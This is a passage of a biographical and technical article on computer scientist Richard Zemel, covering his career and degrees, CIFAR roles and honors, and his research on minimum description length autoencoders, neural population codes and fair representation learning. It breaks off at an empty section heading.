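# Richard Zemel: a career in machine learning from Hinton's Toronto laboratory to Columbia and ARNI

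## Education, posts, CIFAR roles and honors

Richard Zemel (born 1963) is a Canadian-American computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He is a professor at Columbia University in New York and directs ARNI, the AI Institute for Artificial and Natural Intelligence, which studies AI and the brain together with funding from the US National Science Foundation. He took his doctorate in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and in 2017 he helped found the Vector Institute, an independent non-profit for machine learning research in Toronto. A 2013 paper by Zemel and four colleagues played an influential part in creating the subfield of fairness in machine learning, according to *Test of Time* (2023), an award notice from ICML, one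 of the main machine learning conferences. A method from one of his 2017 papers, for recognising a new kind of thing from a handful of examples, has become a standard approach in universities and companies, according to *Dr. Richard Zemel*, a prize citation from the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association (CAIAC).

Most of this work uses neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighting each by the strength of its connection, and passes on a result. Training adjusts these strengths to improve the network's output. In producing its output, the network turns its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a representation, which is an internal description, usually a list of numbers. A good representation gives two photographs of the same dog similar descriptions even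 if few of their pixels match. A label is the right answer for an example, such as the word "dog" attached to a photograph. Labeling takes human effort and most data have no labels, so researchers are interested in unsupervised learning, which means learning structure from data without labels. Zemel wrote his doctoral thesis on unsupervised learning.

### The route into AI

Zemel came to the field in high school "by sheer luck", he said in Columbia Engineering's *AI on the Brain*, an interview from the months after ARNI's launch in 2023. He grew up in Pittsburgh, where he cut the lawn of his neighbour Hans Berliner, a chess champion and a programmer at Carnegie Mellon University. Berliner had written one of the early chess programs and the best backgammon program of the time. Zemel talked to him about the work, and Berliner offered him a summer position at Carnegie Mellon.

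Zemel earned his degree in history and science at Harvard. Seymour Papert, one of the founders of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), supervised his thesis on the history of AI. Zemel interviewed Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, Edward Feigenbaum and Marvin Minsky, which was remarkable access for an undergraduate in the early 1980s. Simon and Newell had written some of the first programs to prove theorems. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, and Minsky had built up the MIT laboratory with Papert.

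Most of them expected intelligence to come from manipulating symbols by explicit rules. Minsky and Papert had also published *Perceptrons* in 1969, a book of proofs about what simple neural networks cannot compute, and many researchers later blamed it for the decline in neural network research that followed. So Zemel learned the history of AI largely from the camp opposite the one he later joined. After Harvard he worked at an AI startup. He took up neural networks only in graduate school and, by his own account, has worked on them ever since.

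### Degrees and posts

Columbia Engineering's official profile, *Richard Zemel*, gives the dates of his professorships and lists his roles at Amazon and ARNI. Columbia Computer Science gives the years of his degrees, and the University of Toronto's *Brief Academic Bio* lists his postdoctoral fellowships and the startup SmartFinance. CIFAR, the Vector Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton list his remaining roles on their pages about him.

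| Years | Degree or post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | BA, History and Science | Harvard University |
| 1989 | MS, Computer Science | University of Toronto |
| 1993 or 1994 | PhD, Computer Science | University of Toronto |
| Before 1996 | Postdoctoral fellow | Salk Institute; Carnegie Mellon University |
| 1996–2000 | Assistant professor, Psychology and Computer Science | University of Arizona |
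| 2000–2001 | Assistant professor | University of Toronto |
| 2001–2009 | Associate professor | University of Toronto |
| 2009–2021 | Professor (then on leave, 2021–22) | University of Toronto |
| 2017–2021 | Research director | Vector Institute |
| From 2018 | Industrial Research Chair in Machine Learning | University of Toronto |
| From 2021 | Professor, now Trianthe Dakolias Professor | Columbia University |
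| From 2021 | Amazon Scholar | Amazon |
| From 2023 | Director | ARNI |
| Year unknown | Co-founder | SmartFinance |
| Year unknown | Research scientist | Google Brain |
| Year unknown | Chief scientist for machine learning | Creative Destruction Lab, Toronto |
| Year unknown | Visitor, School of Mathematics (three terms) | Institute for Advanced Study |

Several of these posts connect Zemel's academic career to industry. SmartFinance is a financial technology company specialising in data enrichment and language processing. The Creative Destruction Lab is a programme for startups at the University of Toronto's business school. Amazon Scholars are academics who work for the company part-time and keep their university posts. NSERC, Canada's science funding council, pays for industrial chairs jointly with a company, which was Google for Zemel's chair. Vector Institute (2018) announced the chair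 in January of that year.

Sources give different years for Zemel's doctorate. The catalogue entry for his thesis, *A minimum description length framework for unsupervised learning* (1994), gives 1994, as do Columbia Computer Science, CAIAC and the Institute for Advanced Study's *Richard Zemel*. The University of Toronto biography gives 1993. The Vector Institute's *Richard Zemel* does too, but whole sentences in it match the Toronto text, so it is probably a copy and adds no independent support. Zemel may have defended the thesis in 1993 and received the degree in 1994, which would explain both dates. Without a record of the defence, this is a guess, and 1994 is the safer year to cite.

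The evidence for the Vector directorship is better. Columbia Engineering dates its start to 2018, but a press release by the Vector Institute (2017), from 31 October of that year, already quotes Zemel as research director on his priority "since Vector's launch". CAIAC also gives 2017, which must be correct. The 2018 date might reflect a later formality, since Vector's first president took office only in January 2018. The end of the term is clear enough, because the Vector Institute's *Graham Taylor named Vector Research Director* (2022) dates Taylor's interim tenure in the same job from August 2021.

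That fits the move to New York. Columbia Engineering dates Zemel's professorship from 2021, and CAIAC says he took leave from Toronto that year to join Columbia. No official biography puts the move in 2022. That year appears only in a note on his University of Toronto homepage, which says he was on leave in 2021–2022 and taking no new students. It is less certain when the Toronto post formally ended. Columbia gives 2021 as the end date, but a professor on leave still holds the job, so the post probably ended formally in 2022 or later.

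### CIFAR: a fellowship and a chair

Zemel's biographies mention two different honors from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, that are easy to confuse. CIFAR dates from 1982 and supports more than 400 researchers and advisors, about half of them outside Canada. They keep their university jobs and meet in long-running programs on shared questions. Zemel's program was Learning in Machines & Brains, which combines machine learning with neuroscience.

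CIFAR's *Fellows & Advisors* defines a fellow as someone who joins a program at the invitation of its directors and advisors and receives unrestricted research money every year. An associate fellow is invited in the same way, but the definition doesn't mention money.

According to CIFAR, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are meant to recruit leading AI researchers to Canada and keep those already there. The chairs are the centrepiece of the national AI strategy that the Canadian government appointed CIFAR in 2017 to develop and lead. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Schwartz Reisman Faculty Affiliates Duvenaud and Zemel named Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* reports a budget of $125 million for the strategy. Each holder gets five years of dedicated funding. Unlike CIFAR fellows, who can live abroad, chair holders work in Canada, at one of three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or Vector in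 Toronto.

Zemel held both. Sources disagree about his rank in the fellowship. CIFAR's *Richard Zemel*, a biography from his Vector years, lists him as an associate fellow. The Vector Institute and the University of Toronto homepage give "Senior Fellow", and Columbia Engineering gives "Fellow". Senior fellow was a CIFAR grade at least for a time, since the Vector Institute listed it in 2017 for another Toronto researcher, David Fleet. CIFAR no longer includes it among its roles. The titles may belong to different years, but none of these biographies gives a start or end date. Columbia's statement that Zemel "is a Fellow" is probably out of date, because CIFAR did not include him in its 2026 list of fellows and advisors.

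Sources differ on when Zemel became a CIFAR AI Chair. CIFAR's biography of him gives 2019 and Columbia's profile gives 2020, but the public announcement came on 19 January 2021, when CIFAR (2021) presented a new cohort. The University of Toronto's *Four U of T computer science researchers named CIFAR AI Chairs* reports that the cohort had 29 new chairs across the country, including Zemel, David Duvenaud, Michael Brudno and Rahul Krishnan from the university's computer science department. The gap between 2019 and 2021 looks like an ordinary delay between appointment and announcement. CIFAR's *Graham Taylor* similarly dates the appointment of Taylor, Zemel's successor at Vector, to 2017, although CIFAR announced its first cohort only in 2018. Columbia's date of 2020 is harder to explain, but it might be the year the funding began.

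Zemel can't have held the chair in Toronto for long after the announcement, because he left for Columbia the same year. The move most likely ended the appointment, given the rule about where chair holders work. CIFAR records a renewal for Taylor in 2023 but none for Zemel.

### Honors

Zemel's earliest research prize was probably the Young Investigator Award from the Office of Naval Research (ONR), a US Navy agency that funds basic science. The biographies don't give a year, but the award goes to promising academics early in their careers, which suggests he received it during his Arizona period or soon after. The University of Toronto also lists an undated Presidential Scholar Award.

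The awards from Zemel's Toronto years are better documented. CIFAR lists two accelerator supplements from NSERC, in 2009 and 2014, which add money to an existing research grant, and seven Dean's Excellence Awards from the university between 2005 and 2014. In 2016 he received the Pioneers of AI award, which recognises AI research, from NVIDIA, whose graphics processors do much of the computing for neural networks.

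Zemel won two larger prizes in 2023. One was the Test of Time award from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which goes to a paper from ten years earlier that has had a lasting effect. The program chairs considered every paper from the 2013 conference, narrowed them to three that others had cited and built on, and chose *Learning Fair Representations*, which Zemel wrote with Yu Wu, Kevin Swersky, Toniann Pitassi and Cynthia Dwork.

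Zemel received the 2023 Lifetime Achievement Award of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association (CAIAC). According to the University of Toronto's *Richard Zemel receives 2023 CAIAC Lifetime Achievement Award*, it is the association's highest honour and goes to researchers with more than 25 years of outstanding academic work. Hinton had received it before him. CAIAC counted 19 doctoral graduates and 8 postdoctoral researchers under Zemel's supervision, 60,133 citations of his work, and an h-index of 76, meaning that 76 of his papers had at least 76 citations each. CAIAC was too generous in crediting his doctorate with developing the autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its own input from a code. Other researchers had trained such networks in the 1980s, and Zemel's thesis gave them a new theoretical basis.

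Columbia Engineering lists no personal honor for Zemel after 2023. In October 2026, its *Dana Foundation to Fund Neuroscience and AI Education Pilot* (2026) announced a Dana Foundation grant to ARNI as an institute for a high-school course on neuroscience and AI.

### Running the conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so conference organizers influence what the field reads. As program chair of NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, Zemel oversaw the selection of papers in 2010, and as general chair in 2011 he was responsible for the whole event. He later sat on the executive board of the society that runs NeurIPS, and Columbia Engineering now lists him as a member of the society's advisory board. In 2021 he was general chair of FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and he is on its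 steering committee.

Zemel also changed how conferences assign papers to reviewers. He and Laurent Charlin developed the Toronto Paper Matching System, which compares the text of each submission with the available reviewers' own writing and suggests who is qualified to review it. A large conference has thousands of submissions, too many for a chair to assign by hand. The University of Toronto lists NeurIPS, ICML and the computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV among the system's users.

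## Compression and population codes, from the doctorate to Arizona

A network trained on labelled photographs learns to predict the labels. Without labels, a researcher has to choose another quantity for training to improve, and in his doctoral thesis Zemel chose the length of a message describing the data. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. It holds that the best model of some data is the one that lets a sender communicate them in the fewest bits, including the bits that describe the model. Regularities in the data make short messages possible. For example, if every picture in a set shows one smooth curve, the sender can transmit a few heights along the curve and leave out most of the pixels.

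Zemel developed the method with Hinton, and their joint papers explain it. Those papers date the thesis to 1993, which makes it more likely that he defended it that year.

### The sender and the receiver

Hinton and Zemel, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (1993), imagine a sender who has a set of images and a receiver who must rebuild them exactly. According to Claude Shannon's coding theorem, if both sides have agreed that a value has probability p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, so a value with probability 1/8 takes three bits. The sender could transmit every pixel separately, but neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other, so she would send the same information many times.

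With an autoencoder, she can send the image in fewer bits. Its recognition weights (the connection strengths on the input side) turn the image into a code, and its generative weights turn the code back into an approximate copy. She sends the code, then the corrections that make the copy exact. The bits for the code are the code cost, and the bits for the corrections are the reconstruction cost. The receiver also needs the generative weights, which she sends once, and the bits for these are the model cost.

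Hinton and Zemel left out the model cost, reasoning that it is counted only once and so becomes negligible with enough data. They conceded that it is usually very important in MDL because it penalises overly complex models.

Most unsupervised methods for neural networks at the time were variations on two older techniques, and both fit this scheme. Vector quantization matches each input to the nearest of m stored patterns, so a code takes at most log₂ m bits, but a code that carries N bits needs 2^N stored patterns, each with its own unit. Principal components analysis describes an input as a sum of fixed patterns in varying amounts. Its units combine, so a few of them can describe many inputs, but the mapping is linear and misses any structure that a weighted sum can't express. Hinton and Zemel wanted a nonlinear mapping with units that combine.

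### Getting a bit back

They defined the energy of a code as the total number of bits it costs to send an image with it:

E_i = −log π_i + R_i

Here π_i is the probability the sender and receiver have agreed to assign to code i, and R_i is the reconstruction cost, which grows with the squared error of the copy.

In *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network*, Hinton and Zemel (1996) explain why having two equally good codes for an image saves a bit. Suppose each code has an energy of 10 bits, meaning that it takes 10 bits to send the code and the corrections needed to rebuild the image from it. The sender also has unrelated data to transmit, already compressed so far that they look like random bits. She uses the next of these bits to choose between the codes, sending the first code for a 0 and the second for a 1. The receiver rebuilds the image, works out which two codes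 she was choosing between, and learns the random bit from the one she sent. The 10 bits have delivered the image and one bit of the other data, so the image accounts for only 9.

The receiver, however, can only work out the sender's options if he has the recognition weights, which she never sends. He gets them by waiting until he has rebuilt the whole training set and then running the same learning procedure that she ran. Hinton and Zemel call the argument "slightly baroque". The game is a way to derive the quantity that training should minimise, and nobody actually transmits anything.

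In general the sender picks code i with probability p_i. Her average message is Σ p_i E_i bits long. The random bits she uses up in choosing number, on average, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, the entropy of her choice, and the receiver gets all of them back. The description length of the image is therefore

F = Σ p_i E_i − H

Physicists know this expression as the Helmholtz free energy. The first term favours cheap codes and the second rewards spreading the choice over several.

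To find the best probabilities, write Z for Σ e^(−E_j) and q_i for e^(−E_i)/Z. Then E_i equals −log q_i − log Z, and substituting this into F gives

F = −log Z + Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i)

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities p are from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So F is lowest when

p_i = e^(−E_i) / Σ e^(−E_j)

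which is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. (The e belongs to natural logarithms. With energies in bits, 2 takes its place.) For the two 10-bit codes the formula gives one half each and F = 9. It also shows that a worse code is still worth something. With one code of 10 bits and another of 12, the sender should take the cheaper one four times out of five, and her cost is about 9.68 bits.

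### Why a wrong distribution still works

With a single group of units, the computer can calculate every energy and use the best probabilities. Hinton and Zemel's network had several groups and picked one unit from each. With d groups of m units there are m^d possible codes, so 24 units in four groups of six give 1,296 codes, compared with 24 for a single group. This growth also makes the best probabilities impractical to calculate, since twenty groups of six would have more than three million billion codes.

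Hinton and Zemel therefore made the choice in each group independent of the others, which takes only d small sets of probabilities. These probabilities are generally wrong, because the best unit in one group depends on the choices in the rest. But the second formula for F shows how much length the error adds. F can't fall below −log Z whatever probabilities the sender uses, so the length she achieves is an upper bound on the shortest possible length. For example, if she chose evenly between the 10-bit and the 12-bit code, she would send 11 bits on average and get one back, for a net length of 10 bits, about a third of a bit above the optimum.

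Training can then lower the bound F without calculating the optimum. Lowering F improves the model, brings the recognition weights closer to the right probabilities, or both. It also steers the generative weights towards models for which independent choices are nearly right. This makes learning feasible, but it biases the method towards models with easy inference, even when a different model would fit the data better.

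The main test used 200 images, each 8 by 12 pixels, of simple curves drawn through five points with random heights. After training, each of the four groups of six units represented the height of one segment of the curve. New images needed about 18 bits for reconstruction and 7 for the code, 25 in all. A single group of 24 units needed 36 bits for reconstruction and 4 for the code, 40 in all. Four separate quantizers, each trained on its own vertical strip of the image, needed 5 more bits than the cooperating groups because they couldn't blend the segments smoothly. A linear network with 24 units needed slightly fewer bits for reconstruction but many more for the code.

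These figures leave out the bits needed to send the model's weights. Twenty-four units connected to 96 pixels have 2,304 generative weights, and sending those could easily take more bits than 200 messages of 25 bits each. But the single group of 24 has just as many weights, so the omission doesn't explain its 15-bit disadvantage.

In a second experiment, each input had two halves, and each half was one of 13 patterns, which made 169 combinations. A network with two groups of 15 units used one group for each half. It used 13 units in each group and switched off the other two. Its total cost almost equalled the theoretical minimum. When the experimenters left one combination out of training, the network still reconstructed it without error because it had learned the patterns in each half separately.

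Z is the probability that the generative weights assign to the image, up to a constant for the precision of the pixels, so the upper bound on message length is also a lower bound on log probability. In 1995 Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist, published a larger model, the Helmholtz machine, with Hinton, Radford Neal and Zemel. It has several layers, with one network that infers causes from data and another that generates data from causes. Training raises the same lower bound.

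Variational autoencoders, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, maximise the same kind of bound. Their usual training loss is F, rearranged as the average reconstruction loss plus the divergence between the chosen code probabilities and the agreed ones. They added continuous codes and a practical way to train deep networks when the code is chosen at random. Hinton and Zemel had avoided the need for such a method by using linear output units, which let them calculate the average error exactly.

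The autoencoder, which CAIAC credits to Zemel's doctorate, had already appeared in work published in 1989 by Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik, and by Hinton alone. The 1993 paper uses that framework and adds a new objective that includes the number of bits in the code as well as the error.

### Codes that many units share

If the sender encodes each unit's activity separately, it sends the same information twice when two units carry it, so training removes the overlap. Brains don't seem to remove redundancy in this way. Many brain areas use population codes, in which a large number of neurons, each tuned to a different value of some quantity, respond together. A neuron that prefers upward motion also responds somewhat to motion up and to the left, and the pattern over all the neurons gives the direction. The redundancy protects the code when single neurons fail. The pattern can also distinguish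 many more values than there are neurons.

Zemel and Hinton showed in *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length* that MDL can produce population codes if the sender describes the hidden units' activities jointly. They gave each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) a position in an "implicit space", such as a plane. If the active units form a bump of standard shape in that space, the sender needs to transmit only the bump's centre, and the receiver can work out each unit's activity from its distance to the centre. Training adjusted the units' positions along with the weights to minimise both the reconstruction error and the mismatch between the actual activities and a perfect bump.

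In the first experiment, the images were 8 by 8 pixels and showed a simple shape at a random place. The network had 100 hidden units with random positions in the plane. After 25 passes through 400 images, each unit responded to shapes in one neighbourhood, and together the units covered all the places where the shape could appear. Although the code has 100 numbers and the image only 64 pixels, the code is compressed because two coordinates are enough to describe all 100 numbers.

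When the shape could also rotate, Zemel and Hinton gave each unit a third coordinate, and the network needed 60 passes through 1,000 images. Another experiment mixed horizontal and vertical bars. The units formed a cluster for each kind of bar in opposite corners of the plane, so the network represented a third property in only two dimensions. Earlier methods such as Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising maps would have had trouble doing this because they fix in advance which units are neighbours. Zemel and Hinton still had to choose the number of dimensions themselves, but they were working on a version that would penalise each coordinate and so discard the ones it didn't need.

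### Motion and attention at Salk and Carnegie Mellon

Zemel applied these ideas to the brain during four years as a postdoctoral researcher at the Salk Institute and Carnegie Mellon. At Salk he worked with Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of computational neuroscience. They modelled MST, an area of the monkey's visual cortex where many cells respond best to large patterns that expand, rotate or spiral. Such patterns sweep across the eye as an animal walks, and earlier modellers had proposed that each cell represents a direction of travel.

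In *Grouping Components of Three-Dimensional Moving Objects In Area MST of Visual Cortex*, Zemel and Sejnowski started from the fact that each moving object produces its own spiral pattern, so a scene with several moving objects contains several patterns in different parts of the view. They proposed that an MST cell signals a part of the motion that has a single cause, so that the active cells together divide the scene into objects.

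To test this, they made computer-generated films of 15 frames. Each showed one to four objects, from a collection that included a snail, a teapot and a block of Swiss cheese, as seen by an observer who was walking and moving her eyes. A program estimated the motion at each point of a 21-by-31 grid, and four units per point, tuned to different directions, imitated the cells that supply MST with its input. The network, an autoencoder, then learned to reproduce this input. Its units became tuned to patterns of coherent motion and matched many known properties of MST cells.

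The match supports the idea that MST compresses its input, but it is weaker evidence for grouping by object. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (2019) describes a later model that also learned without labels and developed units like MST cells. In that model, 64 units could represent the visual motion that an observer's own movement produces, starting from 9,000 simulated inputs. If a model of self-motion produces similar cells, the similarity doesn't show which account is right. In 2012, Mineault, Khawaja and colleagues still described the computations behind the cells' selectivity as unknown.

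Zemel and Sejnowski also worked on depth with Gray, Pouget and colleagues. *Reliable disparity estimation through selective integration* models how the visual system estimates disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates distance.

At Carnegie Mellon, Zemel worked in the psychology department and extended his work on grouping to human subjects. Psychologists already knew that people can report two properties of one object as accurately as a single property, but find it harder when the two properties belong to different objects. This suggests that attention selects whole objects, though other explanations were possible. In 1998, Behrmann, Zemel and Mozer reported the same advantage for single objects in response times. The collaboration probably began at Carnegie Mellon, where Marlene Behrmann was a psychologist, although Zemel had moved to Arizona by the time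 the study appeared.

Zemel and colleagues (2002) followed this up in *Experience-dependent perceptual grouping and object-based attention* with four experiments on unfamiliar shapes. People responded faster to features on a single object even if they had first seen its shape only recently. The effect held for fragments that the usual rules of visual completion wouldn't join. So people group features partly by what they have learned belongs together, and Zemel's networks learned the same kind of regularity from images.

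### Reading uncertainty from neurons

In Arizona, Zemel returned to population codes with Dayan and Alexandre Pouget, another computational neuroscientist. Most researchers assumed that a population of neurons represents one value, such as the direction of a moving dot, and asked how best to recover it. In *Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes* (1998), Zemel, Dayan and Pouget asked whether the population's activity could represent a whole probability distribution, a possibility Hinton had suggested in 1992.

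One of their examples was a rat that can't tell which of two corners it is in. Cells in its hippocampus, called place cells, each fire when the rat is in a particular spot, so the cells for both corners should presumably fire. The standard model can't recover both locations from such a pattern. It assumes that one true value x sets each cell's average firing rate, through a bell-shaped tuning curve of width σ, and that the number of spikes varies randomly around this average (a Poisson distribution). Working backwards with Bayes' rule always gives a single bell curve, centred on the average of the cells' preferred values, weighted by their spike counts, with a variance of σ² divided by the total number of spikes. For this rat, the centre lies between the two corners, where the rat certainly isn't. And because a single spike already narrows the curve to width σ, no pattern of firing can express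 more uncertainty than that.

Charles Anderson and David Van Essen had already proposed an alternative that adds up one fixed curve per cell, weighted by the cell's activity. It works well when the rat could be in either of two corners, but it fails when the rat knows exactly where it is, because a sum of wide curves can't produce a narrow one.

Zemel and his colleagues changed the first step of the standard model. In their version, a cell's average rate is its tuning curve averaged over the whole distribution:

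average rate of cell i = ∫ P(x) f_i(x) dx

where f_i is the tuning curve of the cell and P(x) is the probability of each position. To decode the activity, a program searches for the distribution that best explains the observed spikes, with a preference for smooth ones.

They compared the methods in simulations with 50 cells, whose curves had a width of 0.3. Anderson and Van Essen's method and the new one both recovered distributions of width 1.0, with one peak or two. Only the new method recovered distributions of width 0.2. The standard model turned the broad two-peaked distribution into a single spike. The new method was also less affected by random variation in the firing. Both it and Anderson and Van Essen's method had trouble with uncertainty about whether there was an object at all, mainly because cells can't fire a fraction of a spike.

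These results concern how much information a population can hold. Zemel and colleagues called their decoder "quite nonbiological" and used it only as a standard for measuring what simpler operations in the brain might preserve. They also knew of no recordings of place cells in a confused rat, so the double activity was a prediction. They argued partly on grounds of efficiency, writing that "an entire collection of cells is a terrible thing to waste" on one value when a distribution is no harder to represent.

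Such a code works only if the connections among a population's cells don't destroy it. Zemel and Pillow examined this problem in *Encoding multiple orientations in a recurrent network* (2000), for cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to the orientation of a line. Jonathan Pillow had been a student at Arizona, and the Office of Naval Research award paid for the work. In a leading model, connections among the cells sharpened their response to one line but distorted their response to two. If the lines differed by less than 45 degrees, the model merged them into one line at the average angle, and if they differed by more, it represented them as almost perpendicular.

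Zemel and Pillow trained the connections on examples with one, two or three lines. Their network held a separate stable pattern for each case, and the 1998 decoder recovered the orientations, even for two lines less than 45 degrees apart. In exchange, the network removed less noise. For the training targets, they assumed that a cell's response to two lines is a scaled sum of its responses to each. Experimenters had found this for motion in another visual area, but there was hardly any data for orientation. The result therefore shows that a network of this kind can preserve several values at once, but not whether the visual cortex does.

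## Fair representations and learning from few examples in Toronto

Zemel returned to Toronto in 2000 and stayed for two decades. He kept working on representations, but shifted from the visual cortex to photographs, text and decisions about people. The University of Toronto credits him with methods for ranking and recommending items, and with programs that caption images and answer questions about them.

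Two of his main collaborators, Toniann Pitassi and Cynthia Dwork, came from theoretical computer science. Pitassi, a Toronto colleague, studies how much time, memory or communication a computation needs. Dwork, then at Microsoft Research and now at Harvard, helped invent differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that an analysis reveals almost nothing about any one person in the data. Raquel Urtasun, who works on computer vision, supervised students with Zemel and later founded the self-driving truck company Waabi.

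Several of the students now run their own research. Mengye Ren, whom Zemel and Urtasun co-supervised, became a professor at New York University, and Laurent Charlin became one at HEC Montréal. Yujia Li went to Google DeepMind and was a lead author of AlphaCode, a program that wrote solutions to programming contest problems. Kevin Swersky co-founded the startup Whetlab, which Twitter bought in 2015, and later joined Google. Jake Snell took a research post at Princeton.

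In 2018, Zemel received a research chair backed by Google. He said in the University of Toronto's *U of T computer science professor named NSERC Industrial Research Chair* that the networks that worked in practice were "big, deep, and opaque", and that "the idea is to try and open the box a bit." He also wanted users to have some control over the output, so that a film recommender, for example, could specialise in one person's taste in horror. His third aim was fairness, which he had been working on since about 2011.

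### Similar people, similar odds

In 2010 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the bank Capital One used a tracking network to decide which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The network sorted people into 66 groups by their browsing, location and shopping. Critics worried that such a system could steer minorities towards worse offers. Deleting race from the data wouldn't prevent this, because other attributes, such as a postcode, can reveal a person's race.

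Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, used this case as their main example. Pitassi and Zemel were among the five authors, and the paper appeared at a conference in 2012. Its central rule is that similar people should be treated similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

x and y are two people, and d(x, y) measures how different they are for the task at hand. M(x) gives the probability that x receives each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and the first has a 70% chance of seeing the better card, the second's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

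The probabilities are essential because a fixed cutoff would always give opposite results to two nearly identical applicants on either side of it, which breaks the rule. A lottery with the same odds for everybody always satisfies it, so the rule alone doesn't determine a classifier. The company also specifies a loss for each outcome for each person, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the probabilities that minimise the expected loss while obeying the rule.

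Dwork and her colleagues chose this rule because the main alternative, statistical parity, permits unfair treatment. Statistical parity requires that a protected group and everyone else receive each outcome at the same rate. An employer could satisfy it by interviewing enough minority candidates but deliberately picking unqualified ones, then cite their failure to justify later discrimination. An advertiser could show an ad to both groups at the same rate but, in one group, show it only to people who are unlikely to want the product.

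The authors proved that the similarity rule guarantees nearly equal rates when the groups are alike, meaning that members of one group would have to move only a short distance, on average, to match the other. If the groups are far apart, equal rates require preferential treatment. For that case, they proposed enforcing equal rates between the groups, keeping the similarity rule within each group, and relaxing it between them.

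The main objection is that someone has to supply the similarity measure d. The authors called this one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggested that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. They pointed out that lenders already use credit scores in this way. But the formula can only enforce a measure that someone has chosen, and people who disagree about fairness often disagree about who counts as similar. They may disagree, for example, about whether an applicant with a lower test score from a poor school is similar to one with a higher score from a rich school.

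### Learning the representation instead

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) made the same criticism of the earlier work, which three of them had helped to write. They thought it had partly reduced the problem of fairness to finding a fair distance measure. It also assigned probabilities only to a given set of people and had no procedure for new people.

They proposed learning a fair representation of each person's data, one that keeps what is useful for a decision but hides whether the person belongs to the protected group. They imagined that an impartial party would convert the data into this representation and that a company, which nobody would need to trust, would make its decisions from the representation alone.

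The representation uses K prototypes, which are points v₁ to v_K in the same space as the data. Each person belongs partly to every prototype, and more to the nearer ones:

P(k | x) = e^(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j e^(−d(x, v_j))

This soft assignment has the same form as the probabilities for choosing codes in Hinton and Zemel's 1993 paper. Training moves the prototypes to minimise a loss with three parts:

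L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

- L_z = Σ_k |M_k⁺ − M_k⁻|, where M_k⁺ is the average probability of prototype k in the protected group and M_k⁻ is the average among everyone else. It is zero when both groups use every prototype at the same rate.
- L_x is the squared error when the program rebuilds each person's data from the prototypes, as an autoencoder would. It discourages the program from throwing information away.
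- L_y measures the error in predicting the label. Each prototype has its own prediction w_k between 0 and 1, and a person's prediction is the average of these, weighted by P(k | x).

The constants A set the balance among the three. If both groups use the prototypes equally, their average predictions are equal. For example, if two prototypes predict 0.9 and 0.2, and both groups use them 60% and 40% of the time, the average prediction is 0.62 for each group.

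The program also learns how much weight to give each attribute in the distance, separately for each group. On one dataset, where the protected attribute was gender, the groups' weights differed most for whether a person had never married. This only partly answers the objection about d, because the program learns whichever distance helps it to rebuild the data, predict the labels and equalise the groups. If the labels record biased decisions, the learned distance can reflect some of that bias.

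### What the experiments found

Zemel and his colleagues tested the method on three datasets and compared it with ordinary logistic regression and two earlier fairness methods. One changed some training labels to equalise the groups, and the other added a bias penalty to logistic regression. The new method had very low discrimination and fairly high accuracy on all three datasets. It also gave the most consistent predictions for people with similar data.

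They plotted these results as bar charts. Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025) give exact figures for two of the datasets in *Learning Representational Disparities*, where they checked their version of the method against the original's values. In the table, discrimination is the difference between the groups' average predictions.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Protected attribute | Accuracy | Discrimination |
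|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Age | 59.4% | 1.5 points |
| Adult Income | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Gender | 65.5% | 1.2 points |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | Any days in hospital that year | Age | 69.0% | 0.2 points |

The accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Only about 15% of the Health patients went to hospital, so predicting "no" for everyone would score about 85% with no discrimination. A constant answer would also score about 70% on the German data and 75% on Adult, though it would be useless to a lender. The accuracy measure partly explains the method's unimpressive scores, since a forecast of 0.6 for a true "yes" earns only 0.6 of a point. Still, these figures are much better evidence that the method removes differences between groups than that it predicts well.

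The researchers also tested the representation itself. On the Adult data, the two groups' rates of using any prototype differed by at most 0.0027. In another experiment, they removed age from the data, trained the representation to predict income, and then used it to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with the raw data, while discrimination by gender was more than 97% lower. Reusing a representation this way mattered for the two-party scheme because the impartial party can't know every decision that companies will want to make.

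A rival approach edits the data directly. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman and colleagues (2014) replace each person's score with the score at the same rank in a distribution midway between the groups. In their invented example, women average 550 on a test and men 400, and a woman with 750 and a man with 500 both end up with 625. The order within each group stays the same, and the change to a person's score is easy to explain to them. But the procedure needs attributes with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped those without one. The learned prototypes of the 2013 method don't have this restriction. AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, includes that method as a step before training a classifier.

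### What equal rates miss

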